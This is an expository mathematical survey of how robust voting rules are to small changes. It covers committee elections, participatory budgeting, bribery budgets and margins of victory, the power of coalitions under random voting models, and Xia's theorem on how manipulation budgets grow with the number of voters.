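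### How much of a committee can one swap replace?

In a parliament elected by district, one changed ballot can affect only one seat, but in a committee chosen from a single list of candidates it can affect several, depending on the voting rule. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) defines a rule's *robustness level* as the largest number of members who can lose their seats when two neighbouring candidates are swapped on one ballot. For a committee of k members, this level is between 1 and k.

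Each of the established rules examined has a level of either 1 or k. The level is 1 for rules that elect the k candidates with the most first places, the highest Borda scores or the highest Copeland scores, because one swap can raise only one candidate's score and lower only one other's, so at most one member loses a place. The level is k for STV and for the *Chamberlin–Courant rule*. Under Chamberlin–Courant, the committee member a voter ranks highest represents that voter, and the rule elects the committee whose members receive the highest total Borda score from the voters they represent.

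The smallest case of a construction by Bredereck and colleagues has three voters and a committee of two:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | X | Y | A | B |
| Voter 2 | A | X | B | Y |
| Voter 3 | B | Y | A | X |

The winning committee is X and B. It gives voters 1 and 3 their first choice and voter 2 their second, and no other pair does as well. A single swap of X and Y in voter 1's ranking replaces both members with Y and A, who now give voters 1 and 2 their first choice and voter 3 their second.

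A low robustness level also makes a winning committee easy to find if the rule elects the committee with the highest score and that score is easy to compute. An algorithm can start with an election whose winners are obvious, such as one in which every voter ranks the same k candidates at the top, and turn it into the real election one swap at a time. If each swap replaces at most one member, the algorithm has only a few committees to compare at each step. The same argument works for any fixed level. Finding a winning Chamberlin–Courant committee is NP-hard, so that rule's robustness level cannot be a small constant unless P = NP.

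Bredereck and colleagues call the minimum number of swaps needed to change the outcome the *robustness radius*. It is quick to compute when the rule counts first places or Borda points, but NP-hard for Copeland committees, even though their robustness level is 1. For STV and Chamberlin–Courant, it is NP-hard even to tell whether one swap is enough. In simulations with 50 voters, ten candidates and committees of three, Borda committees took the most random swaps to change, on average.

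*Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2026) finds the same two extremes for approval ballots. If the k candidates with the most approvals win, adding, removing or moving one approval replaces at most one committee member. The same change can replace every member under the rules designed for proportional or diverse committees.

Adding a single approval can also replace a whole committee under a simple scoring rule. In *satisfaction approval voting*, each voter has one point and divides it equally among the candidates they approve. Suppose one voter approves A1, A2 and A3, and another approves B1, B2 and B3. All six candidates have a third of a point, and a tie-break gives the three places to the As. If the first voter also approves B1, the As drop to a quarter of a point each, and all three Bs win. Moving an approval from one candidate to another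 can replace only one member, because the voter's point is still split the same number of ways.

### How close did a losing candidate come?

A losing candidate may want to know how many changes to the votes would have elected them. Scores do not always show this. A Copeland score, for example, is the same whether a candidate loses a head-to-head contest narrowly or heavily, and some committee rules score only whole committees. Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon (2017), in *Bribery as a Measure of Candidate Success*, propose using the minimum number of approvals that must change for the candidate to win.

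Their example has nine voters and a committee of two. A has seven approvals, B has five, C has four and P has one, so A and B win. If P wins ties, P needs four added approvals to get in. Using deletions alone takes seven, four from B and three from C, because both must fall to P's score of one. Moving approvals takes only three, two from B to P and one from C to P. One added approval for C would create a tie for second place. The number of deletions therefore grows with the number of candidates P must overtake, while the number of additions depends only on P's gap to the last winner.

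These measures are easy to compute when the candidates with the most approvals win, unless each move has its own price. With prices, one ballot can still give P only one new approval, so a low-priced move may rule out a more useful one on the same ballot. Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon prove that the priced version is NP-hard even to approximate within any constant factor. Most of the measures are NP-hard for the other committee rules. An exception is the number of approvals that P alone must gain under two rules that fill the committee one place at a time.

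### Choosing projects for a city to fund

In *participatory budgeting*, residents vote on how a city should spend a sum of money. They approve the projects they like, and each project has a cost. A common rule, GreedyAV, goes through the projects from the most approvals to the fewest and funds each one that fits within the remaining money. Suppose a city has 10 units to spend:

| Project | Cost | Approvals |
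|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 50 |
| Y | 4 | 49 |
| P | 5 | 20 |

X takes 7 units, which leaves too little for Y or P. P would need 31 more approvals to overtake X, but two more approvals for Y would put Y first. Y would then take 4 units and leave 6, which is too little for X but enough for P, which takes 5.

*Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) measures how close a losing project came to winning by the cost cut it needed, the approvals it lacked, or the number of its supporters who would have had to stop approving other projects. P could win by cutting its cost to 3 or, if two of its supporters also approved X, by those two withdrawing their approval of X. *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control* (2026) instead counts the rival projects that would have to drop out, which is one for P. Since this count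 assumes that exactly the right rivals leave, the paper also estimates a project's chance of winning after one, two or three random removals. *Algorithms for Candidate Control in Greedy Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) notes that finding the right projects to add or delete is NP-hard even under simple rules like GreedyAV.

It is also hard to compute the fewest approvals that must be added or removed to get a chosen project funded. *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem is NP-complete under GreedyAV, even with a single voter. The briber may have to promote other projects whose costs add up to exactly the right amount, which is much like solving Partition.

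The researchers therefore used random changes to see how fragile real outcomes are. They took 460 elections from Pabulib, a public collection of participatory budgeting data. At each noise level from 0 to 25%, they randomly redrew that share of the ballot entries, keeping the expected number of approvals per voter the same. They ran 100 trials at each level and recorded, for each election, the lowest level at which the set of funded projects changed in more than half of them.

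They compared GreedyAV with three other rules. GreedyCost ranks projects by approvals per unit of cost. Under Phragmén's rule, voters receive imaginary money at a steady rate, and a project's supporters buy it as soon as they can afford it together. The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter an equal part of the city's money at the start. The table shows how many of the 460 outcomes usually changed at or below each noise level:

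| Rule | 5% noise | 10% noise | 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyAV | 17 | 34 | 77 |
| GreedyCost | 41 | 67 | 128 |
| Phragmén | 47 | 86 | 151 |
| Equal Shares | 75 | 121 | 187 |

Most outcomes were robust under every rule. When an outcome did change, usually only a small part of the list changed, and on average more than 95% of the originally funded projects kept their funding. The two proportional rules were more fragile because an extra approval can change which voters pay for a project, and so how much money those voters have left for later projects.

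Random noise is a mild test because most of the changes affect projects far from the funding boundary. In the 2019 vote in Wrzeciono Młociny, part of Warsaw, a project costing 185,472 złoty received 268 approvals and was not funded under GreedyAV. Four cheaper projects ranked just above it, with 269 to 274 approvals. Two well-chosen changes would have moved it past one of them and secured its funding. It took about 102 random changes, or 0.24% of all approvals, to alter the outcome more often than not. At that noise level, a funded project with 209 approvals kept its funding in only 47.5% of the simulations, mostly because of changes to other projects' approvals.

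Boehmer and colleagues suggest that cities run such simulations after every vote. If a funded project's chances keep falling as the noise grows, it may have won by luck. Some other projects' chances fall at first and then recover, which is harder to interpret. For a third group, the chances settle at about 50%. In one vote, this happened to two funded projects with 458 and 555 approvals and two unfunded ones with 457 and 554. The researchers regard such projects as effectively tied, and suggest that the city could choose between them on other grounds or fund them all.

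## What limits on the budget hold for every election?

Unlike the budgets computed so far, some limits on the budget depend only on the voting rule and the numbers of voters and candidates, so they hold for any set of ballots.

### Every rule has elections with a margin of one

Suppose a rule elects a single winner, and at least two candidates can win with n voters. Then some candidate A wins in a profile P, and another candidate wins in a profile Q. If we change P into Q by replacing one voter's ballot at a time, A wins at the start but not at the end, so some replacement must make A lose. The profiles just before and after that replacement differ in one ballot and have different winners, so both have a margin of victory of one.

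In the 100-ballot plurality election, if ties go to A, the sixth switch from A to B changes the winner. The argument also works for swaps on ranked ballots, because repeatedly swapping neighbouring candidates can turn any ranking into any other. Some election therefore has a result that a single swap can change. No rule can guarantee a margin of two or more in every election, although a rule might make margins of one rare.

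### The largest budget for a chosen candidate

A majority-consistent rule elects any candidate ranked first on more than half the ballots. With n ballots, a briber can therefore elect anyone by putting that candidate first on ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 of them (n/2 rounded down, plus one), which is 51 out of 100. Some elections require almost that many changes, because if every voter ranks A first, A keeps a majority until at least half the ballots have changed.

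Plurality, IRV, maximin and Copeland are all majority-consistent. Among positional scoring rules, however, only plurality is, as Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, confirm. The other scoring rules need a different argument, based on the fact that a winner's score cannot be below average. Suppose every voter ranks P last and last place is worth nothing. Each changed ballot gives P at most the points for first place, so even a tie takes at least

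n × (average points per place) / (points for first place)

changed ballots.

Under veto, every place but the last earns one point, so the formula gives n(m − 1)/m. With 100 voters and five candidates, that is 80. Eighty changes are also enough, because the briber can give each of the four rivals 20 last places, leaving P with the other 20. This fits Kondratev and Nesterov's theorem that veto never elects a candidate whom more than 1/m of the voters rank last.

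Under Borda, the average place is worth half as much as first place, so the formula gives n/2. When n is even, that many changes are enough for a tie. The briber pairs each ballot to be changed with one that stays the same, then replaces the first with a reversed copy of the second, with P moved to the top. Each pair then gives P at least m − 1 points and every rival at most m − 1. Changing one more ballot makes P the outright winner.

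Similar calculations give the most ballots a briber can ever need with 100 voters and five candidates:

| Rule | For a tie | For an outright win |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 50 | 51 |
| Approval | 50 | 51 |
| Borda | 50 | 51 |
| 3-approval | 60 | 61 |
| Veto | 80 | 81 |

The Borda figure assumes that the briber dictates the whole ballot. If voters agree only to rank P first, they might all put the same strong rival second. Kondratev and Nesterov show that P is then certain to win only if more than (m − 1)/m of the voters rank P first, or 81 out of 100. They also consider voters who all rank the same three candidates in the top three places, but in different orders. To guarantee that one of the three wins, however many others stand, these voters must make up more than 50% of the electorate under IRV, 60% under plurality with runoff and 75% under plurality.

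A few changed ballots can unseat the current winner even when the budget for P is large. If all 100 voters rank P last under veto, the other four candidates tie and a tie-break picks one of them. Changing a single ballot to rank that winner last elects somebody else, while electing P takes 80 or 81 changes. With 100 voters and five candidates, the margin of victory under veto never exceeds 13. The winner's four rivals share at most 100 last places, so one of them has at most 25, and moving 13 of those to the winner is enough to put that rival ahead.

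### When no budget is enough

If the briber may rewrite every ballot, the budget for any candidate who can win is at most n. The budget is infinite for a candidate whom the rule never elects. For example, under the rule described earlier whose winner depends only on the number of voters, no change to the ballots can make a loser win.

More often, the candidate could win, but not through the permitted changes. Under plurality, for example, deleting voters cannot give a first place to a candidate who has none, so that candidate cannot win outright and can tie only if the organiser deletes every voter. Xia therefore allows budgets in general to be infinite, but notes that the margin of victory is always finite for nontrivial rules.

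### Two candidates and random votes

A rule might still make close results rare. The simplest way to test this is with two candidates, A and B, and voters who each choose by tossing a fair coin. A rule is *balanced* if each candidate wins in half of all possible profiles.

*The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, by Kahn, Kalai and Linial, studies how much a coalition can affect such a rule. The coalition is chosen before the election. Everyone else votes at random, and the coalition then votes knowing all the other ballots. Its *influence* is the probability that the other ballots leave the result undecided. Its influence towards A is how much it can raise A's chance of winning, and under a balanced rule this increase is at most 1/2. Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial introduced these ideas to study how a group of computers can agree on a random bit when some of them may cheat.

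If a coalition of q voters can elect A with probability 99%, then the budget for electing A is at most q in at least 99% of profiles. The reverse does not hold, because a briber can look at the ballots before choosing which ones to change.

If n voters each choose independently between two candidates with equal probability, one candidate's lead over the other has a standard deviation of √n. Under majority rule, a coalition of a few times √n voters can therefore outweigh the random variation in everyone else's votes. With a million voters, about 2,330 who always vote for A give A a 99% chance of winning.

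Other balanced rules are harder for a coalition to control, at least in one direction. In Ben-Or and Linial's *tribes* rule, voters are divided into separate groups, and A wins if at least one group votes unanimously for A. With 710 tribes of ten voters each, a given tribe is unanimous for A with probability 1/1,024, so A wins almost exactly half the time. To give B a 99% chance of winning, a coalition needs a member in about 700 of the tribes. Under majority rule with the same 7,100 voters, a coalition of about 195 voters would be enough. But the ten members of any one tribe can always elect A.

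### Rules that resist small coalitions

Miklós Ajtai and Linial combined many tribes rules into one that resists coalitions working for either candidate. In the version that later papers use, the rule divides the same voters into tribes in many different ways, and A wins only if every division contains a tribe that is unanimous for A. A coalition that fills one tribe therefore settles only one division. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026) state in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* that for every δ > 0 there is a constant c > 0 such that, under this rule, no coalition of at most cn/(log n)² voters can change either candidate's chance of winning by more than δ.

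No balanced rule can do much better. Kahn and colleagues proved that, for each of A and B, some coalition has an influence towards that outcome that approaches the maximum of 1/2 as n grows. The coalition's size only has to exceed n/log n by a factor that grows without limit, however slowly.

The proof starts with the influence of single voters, which averages at least 1/n under a balanced rule. Kahn and colleagues showed that some voter's influence is at least a constant times (log n)/n. Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, explains how to use this bound to build a coalition when extra votes for A never hurt A. The first member is the most influential voter, and fixing that voter's ballot as a vote for A raises A's chance of winning by half the voter's influence. The same step is then repeated with the most influential of the remaining voters.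 Each step adds an amount of order (log n)/n until A is nearly certain to win, so about n/log n steps are enough.

With a million voters and base-2 logarithms, √n is 1,000, n/(log n)² is about 2,500 and n/log n is about 50,000. These figures leave out the theorems' constants, which could change them a great deal, so the theorems describe how the budget grows with the number of voters but don't show how safe a particular election is. The gap between the last two quantities remains open, as Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani reported in September 2026.

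Ajtai and Linial picked their divisions at random and proved that a good choice exists, but they did not give an efficient way to compute the rule. *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (Meka, 2015) gives an efficiently computable rule with the same resistance, up to a constant factor. Under this rule, A's chance of winning is between 40% and 60%. *Resilient functions* (Ivanov and Viola, 2024) gives a rule that brings that chance much closer to one half.

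*Influential Coalitions for Boolean Functions I* (Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai, 2024) notes that under any balanced rule with an even number of voters n, some group of n/2 voters can elect A whatever the others do. The paper also constructs rules under which every coalition of, say, 49% of the voters fails with a probability that shrinks only like a power of 1/n. This disproved a 1989 conjecture that some such coalition always has an exponentially small chance of failure.

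*Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (Filmus, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2019) lets each voter's coin have a different probability of choosing A. Even then, a coalition of order n(log log n)/log n voters can almost always force one of the two results, though it may not be able to choose which.

The same restriction applies when ballots have more than two options. Suppose each voter picks one of n options, and A wins only if nobody picks the option "object". A wins about 37% of the time. One voter can always elect B by objecting, but no small coalition can raise A's chances much, because it cannot stop the others from objecting. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved that, however many options there are, a coalition of order n/√(log n) can almost always force at least one of the results. Friedgut then improved this to n/log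 n with a simpler proof. An OpenAI model, ChatGPT-6 Astra, generated the proof after he suggested which tools to use.

### What these rules give up

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only two-candidate rule that treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike, and always lets an extra vote break a tie. To resist larger coalitions than majority rule does, a balanced rule has to treat voters differently. Under a rule that depends only on the number of votes for each candidate, that number is almost always within a few times √n of n/2, so a coalition on the order of √n voters can change it enough to make either candidate win.

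Voters may still have equal roles in a weaker sense. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of nine voters in three counties, where each county elects a representative by majority and the representatives then decide by majority. If voters 1 to 5 support A and voters 6 to 9 support B, A wins two counties and the election. If voters 5 and 9 exchange ballots, B wins, although the vote totals are the same. Yet no voter has a privileged position, because relabelling the voters and counties can put anyone in anyone else's place.

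This weaker equality can make a result easier to control when the other voters are not random. With more layers of three, a coalition of about n^0.63 voters can force a result however everyone else votes, while majority rule requires more than half. *Equitable Voting Rules* proves that such a coalition must have at least √n members under any rule that gives all voters the same role, and that for every n, some rule of this kind lets a coalition of only about 2√n force a result.

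Resistance to coalitions does not guarantee a large budget either. Let d be the number of ballots that must change to elect A. Under a balanced rule, d is zero in half of all profiles, and changing one ballot alters d by at most one. McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds how far such a quantity strays from its average, implies that d is at most about 2.11√n in 99% of profiles. With a million voters, that is about 2,110 ballots. The corresponding figure for majority rule is about 1,160, so no balanced rule can require twice as many ballots as majority rule by this measure.

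The tribes rule does much worse. In the example with 7,100 voters, a briber who sees the ballots can elect A with at most one change in more than 99% of profiles, by completing a tribe that is one vote short of unanimity. Electing B takes at most three changes in 99% of profiles, one to break each unanimous tribe.

### Supermajorities

Making the budget much larger therefore means giving up balance. A *supermajority rule* does this by keeping the status quo unless a proposal gets a set number of votes, t, that is more than half. If everybody opposes the proposal, passing it takes t changed ballots. If everybody supports it, defeating it takes n − t + 1. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so each extra vote of protection for the status quo removes one from the proposal:

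| Votes needed out of 100 | Changes to pass it from no support | Changes to defeat it from full support |
|---|---|---|
| 51 (simple majority) | 51 | 50 |
| 67 (two-thirds) | 67 | 34 |
| 100 (unanimity) | 100 | 1 |

Close results can still occur under a higher threshold. Under a two-thirds rule, changing one ballot can change the outcome when 66 or 67 of 100 voters support the proposal. But such results are rare if opinion is usually near an even split. If a million people vote by tossing coins, a proposal that needs two-thirds will almost certainly fail, and about 167,000 ballots would have to change for it to pass.

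Xia describes a milder version, which he calls "quite artificial". B wins only if B's lead is at least n^γ votes, where γ is between 1/2 and 1. With a million voters and γ = 3/4, B needs a lead of 31,623 votes, or just under 51.6% of the total. If the vote starts evenly split, reaching that lead takes 15,812 changed ballots.

The drawback of a supermajority requirement is that a minority can overrule a majority. In 2021, 57 of the 100 US senators voted to convict Donald Trump in his impeachment trial, but conviction needed a two-thirds majority, so it failed by ten votes. Under a simple majority it would have succeeded, and seven of the 57 would have had to switch sides to prevent it. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *What if the framers got something critical wrong?* (2023) uses this example to criticise the two-thirds requirement.

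Supporters of supermajorities argue that wrongly making some changes, such as convicting someone or removing a constitutional right, does more harm than wrongly refusing to make them. The argument is weaker when the status quo harms some voters, because the rule then gives extra weight to the voters who benefit from the status quo. Supermajorities are also awkward for filling an office, because there may be no status quo to fall back on if no candidate reaches the threshold.

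## How does the budget usually grow with the number of voters?

Suppose a million people choose between A and B by tossing fair coins. The winner leads by about 800 votes on average, so switching about 400 ballots changes the result. If each voter instead chooses A with probability 51%, A leads by about 20,000 votes and B needs about 10,000 switches. With 100 million voters, the budgets grow to about 4,000 and one million switches. Multiplying the number of voters by 100 therefore multiplies the budget by 10 when opinion is evenly split, and by 100 when it leans slightly to one side.

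The reason is the *central limit theorem*. The sum of many independent random quantities, none of which dominates the rest, approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Count each vote for A as +1 and each vote for B as −1, so that A's lead is the sum. If each voter chooses A with probability p, then

average lead = (2p − 1)n, and standard deviation = 2√(p(1 − p)n).

When p is 1/2, the average lead is zero, leaving only random variation, which grows like √n. When p is 0.51, the average lead among a million voters is 20,000 and the standard deviation is still about 1,000, so the budget for B is between 8,700 and 11,300 ballots in 99% of elections.

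Any fixed bias eventually outweighs the random variation as the electorate grows, but a smaller bias takes more voters. If A's support is 50.05%, the average lead among a million voters is 1,000, or one standard deviation, so B still wins about 16% of the time. Among 100 million voters, the average lead is ten standard deviations.

### Four rates of growth

In 2012 Xia proved that nearly all common voting rules follow this pattern. Fix the number of candidates and draw each ballot independently from the same distribution over rankings, which can be any distribution. As n grows, the minimum budget for a given goal is then, with probability as close to 1 as desired, one of the following:

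- 0, because the ballots already give the wanted result;
- of order √n;
- of order n;
- infinite.

"Of order √n" means between √n/β and β√n, where β is a constant that does not depend on n. A probability closer to 1 may require a larger β.

For example, suppose a million people vote under plurality, and each chooses A with probability 40%, B with 40% and C with 20%. B wins about half the time, so its budget is zero. Otherwise B trails A by about 700 votes on average and needs about 360 voters to switch from A to B. C needs about 133,000 switches, because both rivals have to fall to a third of the vote. With n voters, the budget for B is 0 or of order √n, and the budget for C is of order n. If the only permitted change is adding supporters of A, the budget for C is infinite.

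The theorem covers changing, adding and deleting ballots, any mixture of these, and coalitions whose members all prefer the new winner. It does not cover adding or deleting candidates, or dividing the election into stages. It also does not establish how large n must be before the pattern appears, or how likely each of the four cases is. But if every ranking is equally likely and the rule treats all m candidates alike, the budget for electing a named candidate is 0 with probability about 1/m, and the budget for making that candidate lose is 0 with probability about (m − 1)/m.

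The difference between √n and n also matters to pollsters. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2018), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, study how many randomly chosen ballots are enough to identify the winner when the margin of victory is at least εn. For plurality, the number is of order 1/ε² at any given level of confidence, however many people vote. A poll of fixed size is therefore enough when the margin is of order n, since ε is then constant, but when the margin is of order √n, ε shrinks like 1/√n and the poll has to grow in proportion to the electorate.

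### Rules that compare totals

Xia's theorem applies to *integer generalised scoring rules*. Such a rule converts each ballot into a list of whole numbers, adds the lists entry by entry, and chooses the winner using only the ranking of the totals.

Plurality needs one total per candidate. For IRV with three candidates, nine totals are enough. Three count first places, and the lowest of these determines who is eliminated. The other six give each candidate's votes in each of the three possible final rounds. Xia shows that approval voting, positional scoring rules, plurality with runoff, Bucklin, Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs are also generalised scoring rules. Dodgson's rule is not, because copying every ballot the same number of times can change its winner. Under a generalised scoring rule, copying multiplies every total by the same number, so the order of the totals and the winner stay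 the same.

The proof starts with the gaps between totals. If two totals have the same expected value, the central limit theorem implies that the gap between them is of order √n, with probability as close to 1 as desired. If their expected values differ, the gap is of order n. In the plurality example, the gap between A and B is of order √n, and C trails both by order n.

Changing the winner requires changing the order of some totals. One altered ballot can change the gap between two totals by at most a fixed amount, so closing even a small gap takes on the order of √n ballots.

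To show that the budget cannot fall between √n and n, Xia writes an integer program for each order of the totals that would give the wanted result. The program finds the fewest changes that produce that order. The gaps to overcome grow with n, but the effect of each type of change on the totals stays the same. A 1986 theorem about integer programs then implies that any program with a solution has one no larger than a constant times the largest gap in the program.

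If reordering nearly tied totals is enough, the budget is therefore of order √n. If it is not enough, the briber has to close a gap of order n, which takes a number of changes of order n. If no permitted changes can produce a suitable ordering of the totals, the budget is infinite.

The argument for bribery needs one more step, because the integer programs allow any change to be repeated without limit, while a briber can only change ballots that exist. Each ranking with positive probability appears on order n ballots, so a briber who needs only √n of them will not run out. A briber who needs order n ballots might run out, and the budget could then be infinite.

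Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz describe the same rules geometrically in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012). They represent a profile as a point whose coordinates are the shares of voters who cast each ranking. Flat boundaries divide the space into regions, each with a single winner. With n random ballots, the point lies at a distance of order 1/√n from its expected position, and altering one ballot moves it by an amount of order 1/n. If the expected position is on a boundary between two winners, crossing that boundary usually takes on the order of √n alterations. If the expected position is inside a region, its distance to the boundary does not shrink as n grows, so crossing takes on the order of n alterations.

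One exception to the theorem is the mild supermajority rule described earlier, under which B wins only with a lead of at least n^γ votes. If voters toss fair coins, the budget for B is about n^γ/2. With γ = 3/4, a hundredfold increase in voters multiplies the budget by about 32, compared with 10 for a budget proportional to √n and 100 for one proportional to n. The rule is not a generalised scoring rule, because copying ballots can change the winner. With 10,000 voters, B needs a lead of 1,000, so a lead of 800 is not enough. Replacing each ballot with ten copies raises B's lead to 8,000 but the required lead to only 5,623, so B wins.

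### How large must a coalition be?

In 1785 Condorcet wrote that each voter has very little influence in a large single-stage election. Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, traces the mathematical study of this idea to the 1970s, when Elisha Pazner and Eugene Wesley, and then Bezalel Peleg, showed that the chance that one voter can manipulate a random election tends to zero as the number of voters n grows. Peleg added in a footnote that the same is true of any coalition whose size grows more slowly than √n.

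Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) proved in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* that √n is a threshold for positional scoring rules. They add a coalition of B voters to n voters who cast random ballots. If B grows more slowly than √n, the coalition almost never affects the winner. The n voters' ballots may follow different distributions, provided they are independent and the difference between any two candidates' scores on a single ballot varies enough.

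Under Borda with three candidates, for instance, ten coalition members can change the gap between two candidates by at most 20 points. If a million other voters choose rankings uniformly at random, that gap has a standard deviation of about 1,414 points, and a given pair finishes within 20 points about 1.2% of the time. There are three pairs, so the coalition can affect the winner in at most about 3.5% of elections.

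If B grows faster than √n but more slowly than n, and all the other voters' ballots follow the same distribution, the result depends on the candidates' expected scores. When several candidates tie for the highest expected score, the coalition can almost always elect any of them, but nobody else. In the Borda example, 5,000 members could rank their favourite first and split the last places equally between the two rivals, which would gain the favourite 7,500 points on each rival, more than five standard deviations. When one candidate has the highest expected score, that candidate almost always wins whatever the coalition does.

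Xia and Conitzer (2008) extended the threshold to generalised scoring rules, which they introduced in the same paper, *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*. They showed that a coalition of order n^p, with p below 1/2, can manipulate the outcome with probability at most of order n^(p − 1/2). With p = 1/4 and a million voters, the coalition has about 32 members and the bound is about 3% times an unknown constant.

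These theorems did not cover coalitions of size c√n for fixed c. Tests of the veto rule in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (Walsh, 2009) and of single-winner STV in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) suggested that the chance of success rises gradually around √n, even in larger elections. Mossel and colleagues proved this for every generalised scoring rule, assuming that voters draw their ballots independently from the same distribution, that every ranking is possible, and that every candidate keeps some fixed chance of winning. As n grows, the chance of success approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1 for every positive c, and this limit changes smoothly with c.

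They also distinguish between a coalition fixed in advance and the best coalition that could be chosen after seeing the ballots. With two candidates and a million voters tossing coins, the central limit theorem gives these probabilities:

| Number of voters | A coalition fixed in advance can decide the result | Some coalition of this size can change the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 16% |
| 250 | 20% | 38% |
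| 500 | 38% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

A fixed coalition needs about twice as many members because about half of its members would have voted for the favoured candidate anyway. The right-hand column also gives the probability that the margin of victory is at most the number given.

Mossel and colleagues also proved that a large enough multiple of √n is sufficient under any rule that treats all voters alike, but their formula for the multiple is very conservative. With three candidates and uniformly random rankings, it gives 658√n for a 99% chance of being able to elect anyone. With a million voters, that is 658,000, whereas about 2,400 are enough under plurality. This wider class of rules has no general lower limit of order √n, because some of the rules let any single voter elect anyone. One such rule numbers the m candidates, adds up the numbers of the voters'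 first choices, and elects the candidate whose number matches the remainder after dividing by m.

### The smallest manipulating coalition

The *minimum manipulating coalition* is the smallest group of voters who can change the winner by misreporting their preferences and who all prefer the new winner. Its size is at least the margin of victory, and it is always infinite under majority rule with two candidates.

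With three equally popular candidates and a million voters under plurality, the gap between the top two is about 490 votes on average. A briber must switch about 245 votes from the winner to the runner-up. A coalition has to draw on the third candidate's supporters, as in the 100-ballot election, so it needs about 490 members. Both budgets are of order √n.

Pritchard and Wilson (2009) found that a linear program with only two variables approximates the minimum coalition well for positional scoring rules under *impartial culture*, the model in which every voter picks a ranking independently and uniformly at random. They used this to compare the rules in large elections, and found that resistance to manipulation with five or six candidates is quite different from resistance with three or four, the more familiar cases. Pritchard and Arkadii Slinko had earlier proved that the average margin of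 victory under impartial culture is of order √n for every positional scoring rule, and identified the rules with the largest average margin.

### What each extra voter adds

Xia's 2023 paper gives the probability of influence for every coalition size, including a single voter. Under impartial culture with a fixed number of candidates, at least three, the probability that some coalition of at most B voters can change the winner is of order

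min(B/√n, 1).

The same formula holds if the coalition's members must all prefer the new winner. For large enough n, it applies to Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs, the Schulze rule, IRV and positional scoring rules with whole-number points. Each extra member therefore adds roughly a constant times 1/√n to the probability, until the probability nears its maximum.

For IRV and positional scoring rules other than plurality, the best earlier lower bound for a single manipulator was of order 1/n^67. With a million voters, 1/n^67 is 10^−402, while 1/√n is 10^−3.

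The theorem does not give the constants, which may grow exponentially with the number of candidates. They are easy to calculate for the margin of victory under plurality when B is small compared with √n. The probability that the margin is at most B is about 1.6B/√n with two candidates and 2.9B/√n with three. With a million voters and B = 10, these probabilities are 1.6% and 2.9%.

Making the last-placed candidate win is much less likely. Under any positional scoring rule with whole-number points except veto, the probability that a coalition has both the means and the incentive to do this is of order

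min(B/√n, 1)^(m − 1).

The coalition can change scores only by amounts of order B, so the first and last candidates must already be that close. Everyone else is between them, so all m candidates must be nearly tied. That means m − 1 gaps must be small at once, and each contributes a factor of B/√n to the probability. Leaving out the constants, a coalition of 100 in a million voters gives a probability of 1% with three candidates and 0.01% with five. Doubling the coalition multiplies these probabilities by 4 and 16, respectively.

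Under veto, the probability that a coalition can elect the last-placed candidate is zero. Voters who prefer that candidate to the winner already veto somebody else, so they can only move vetoes from one rival to another. Some rival will always score at least as well as the candidate they want to elect.

### Allowing for less random voters

Xia's results also apply to a *semi-random* model, which replaces impartial culture with a worst case. An imaginary adversary assigns each voter a distribution from a given set, and the voters draw their ballots independently. A second adversary may alter up to a share ψ of the ballots. The results concern the probability that a coalition of size B has influence when both adversaries try to maximize that probability.

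Suppose the set contains two distributions over the six rankings of three candidates. One gives probability 1/4 to each of three rankings and 1/12 to each of the others, and the second swaps these probabilities. The adversary can make all six rankings equally common on average by assigning each distribution to half the voters. If ψ is zero, the probability of influence is again of order min(B/√n, 1). The same is true whenever the adversary can balance the rankings in this way and every distribution gives each ranking at least some fixed positive probability. Without the balancing condition, the probability is still at most of order min(B/√n, 1) for every generalised scoring rule.

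If ψ is fixed above zero, the probability that even a single voter has influence does not shrink as n grows. With a million voters and a ψ of 1%, the second adversary can alter 10,000 ballots. Random variation in the vote count is only on the order of 1,000, so the adversary can usually arrange a near-tie for that voter to decide. The model is therefore useful for finding limits, but it doesn't show how often real elections are close.

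### Are real elections like random ones?

Researchers have long criticised impartial culture as unrealistic because it assumes that no candidate is more popular than another and that voters do not influence each other. The 2012 theorem drops the first assumption by allowing any distribution of opinion, but it still requires independent voters.

Small changes to the voting model can greatly change the budget. *Impartial anonymous culture* makes every possible set of ballot counts equally likely, so with two candidates, A is as likely to get 900,000 of a million votes as 500,000. The average margin is then about 250,000 ballots, compared with 400 when voters toss coins, and the probability of a margin of 1,000 or less is about 0.2% instead of 95%. Slinko reports in *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* that, under this model with three candidates, the probability that some coalition,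 of whatever size, can manipulate an election tends to 7/24 for plurality, 3/16 for Copeland and about 1/2 for Borda. In about 17 of every 24 large plurality elections, therefore, no coalition can manipulate the result, and the minimum coalition size is infinite.

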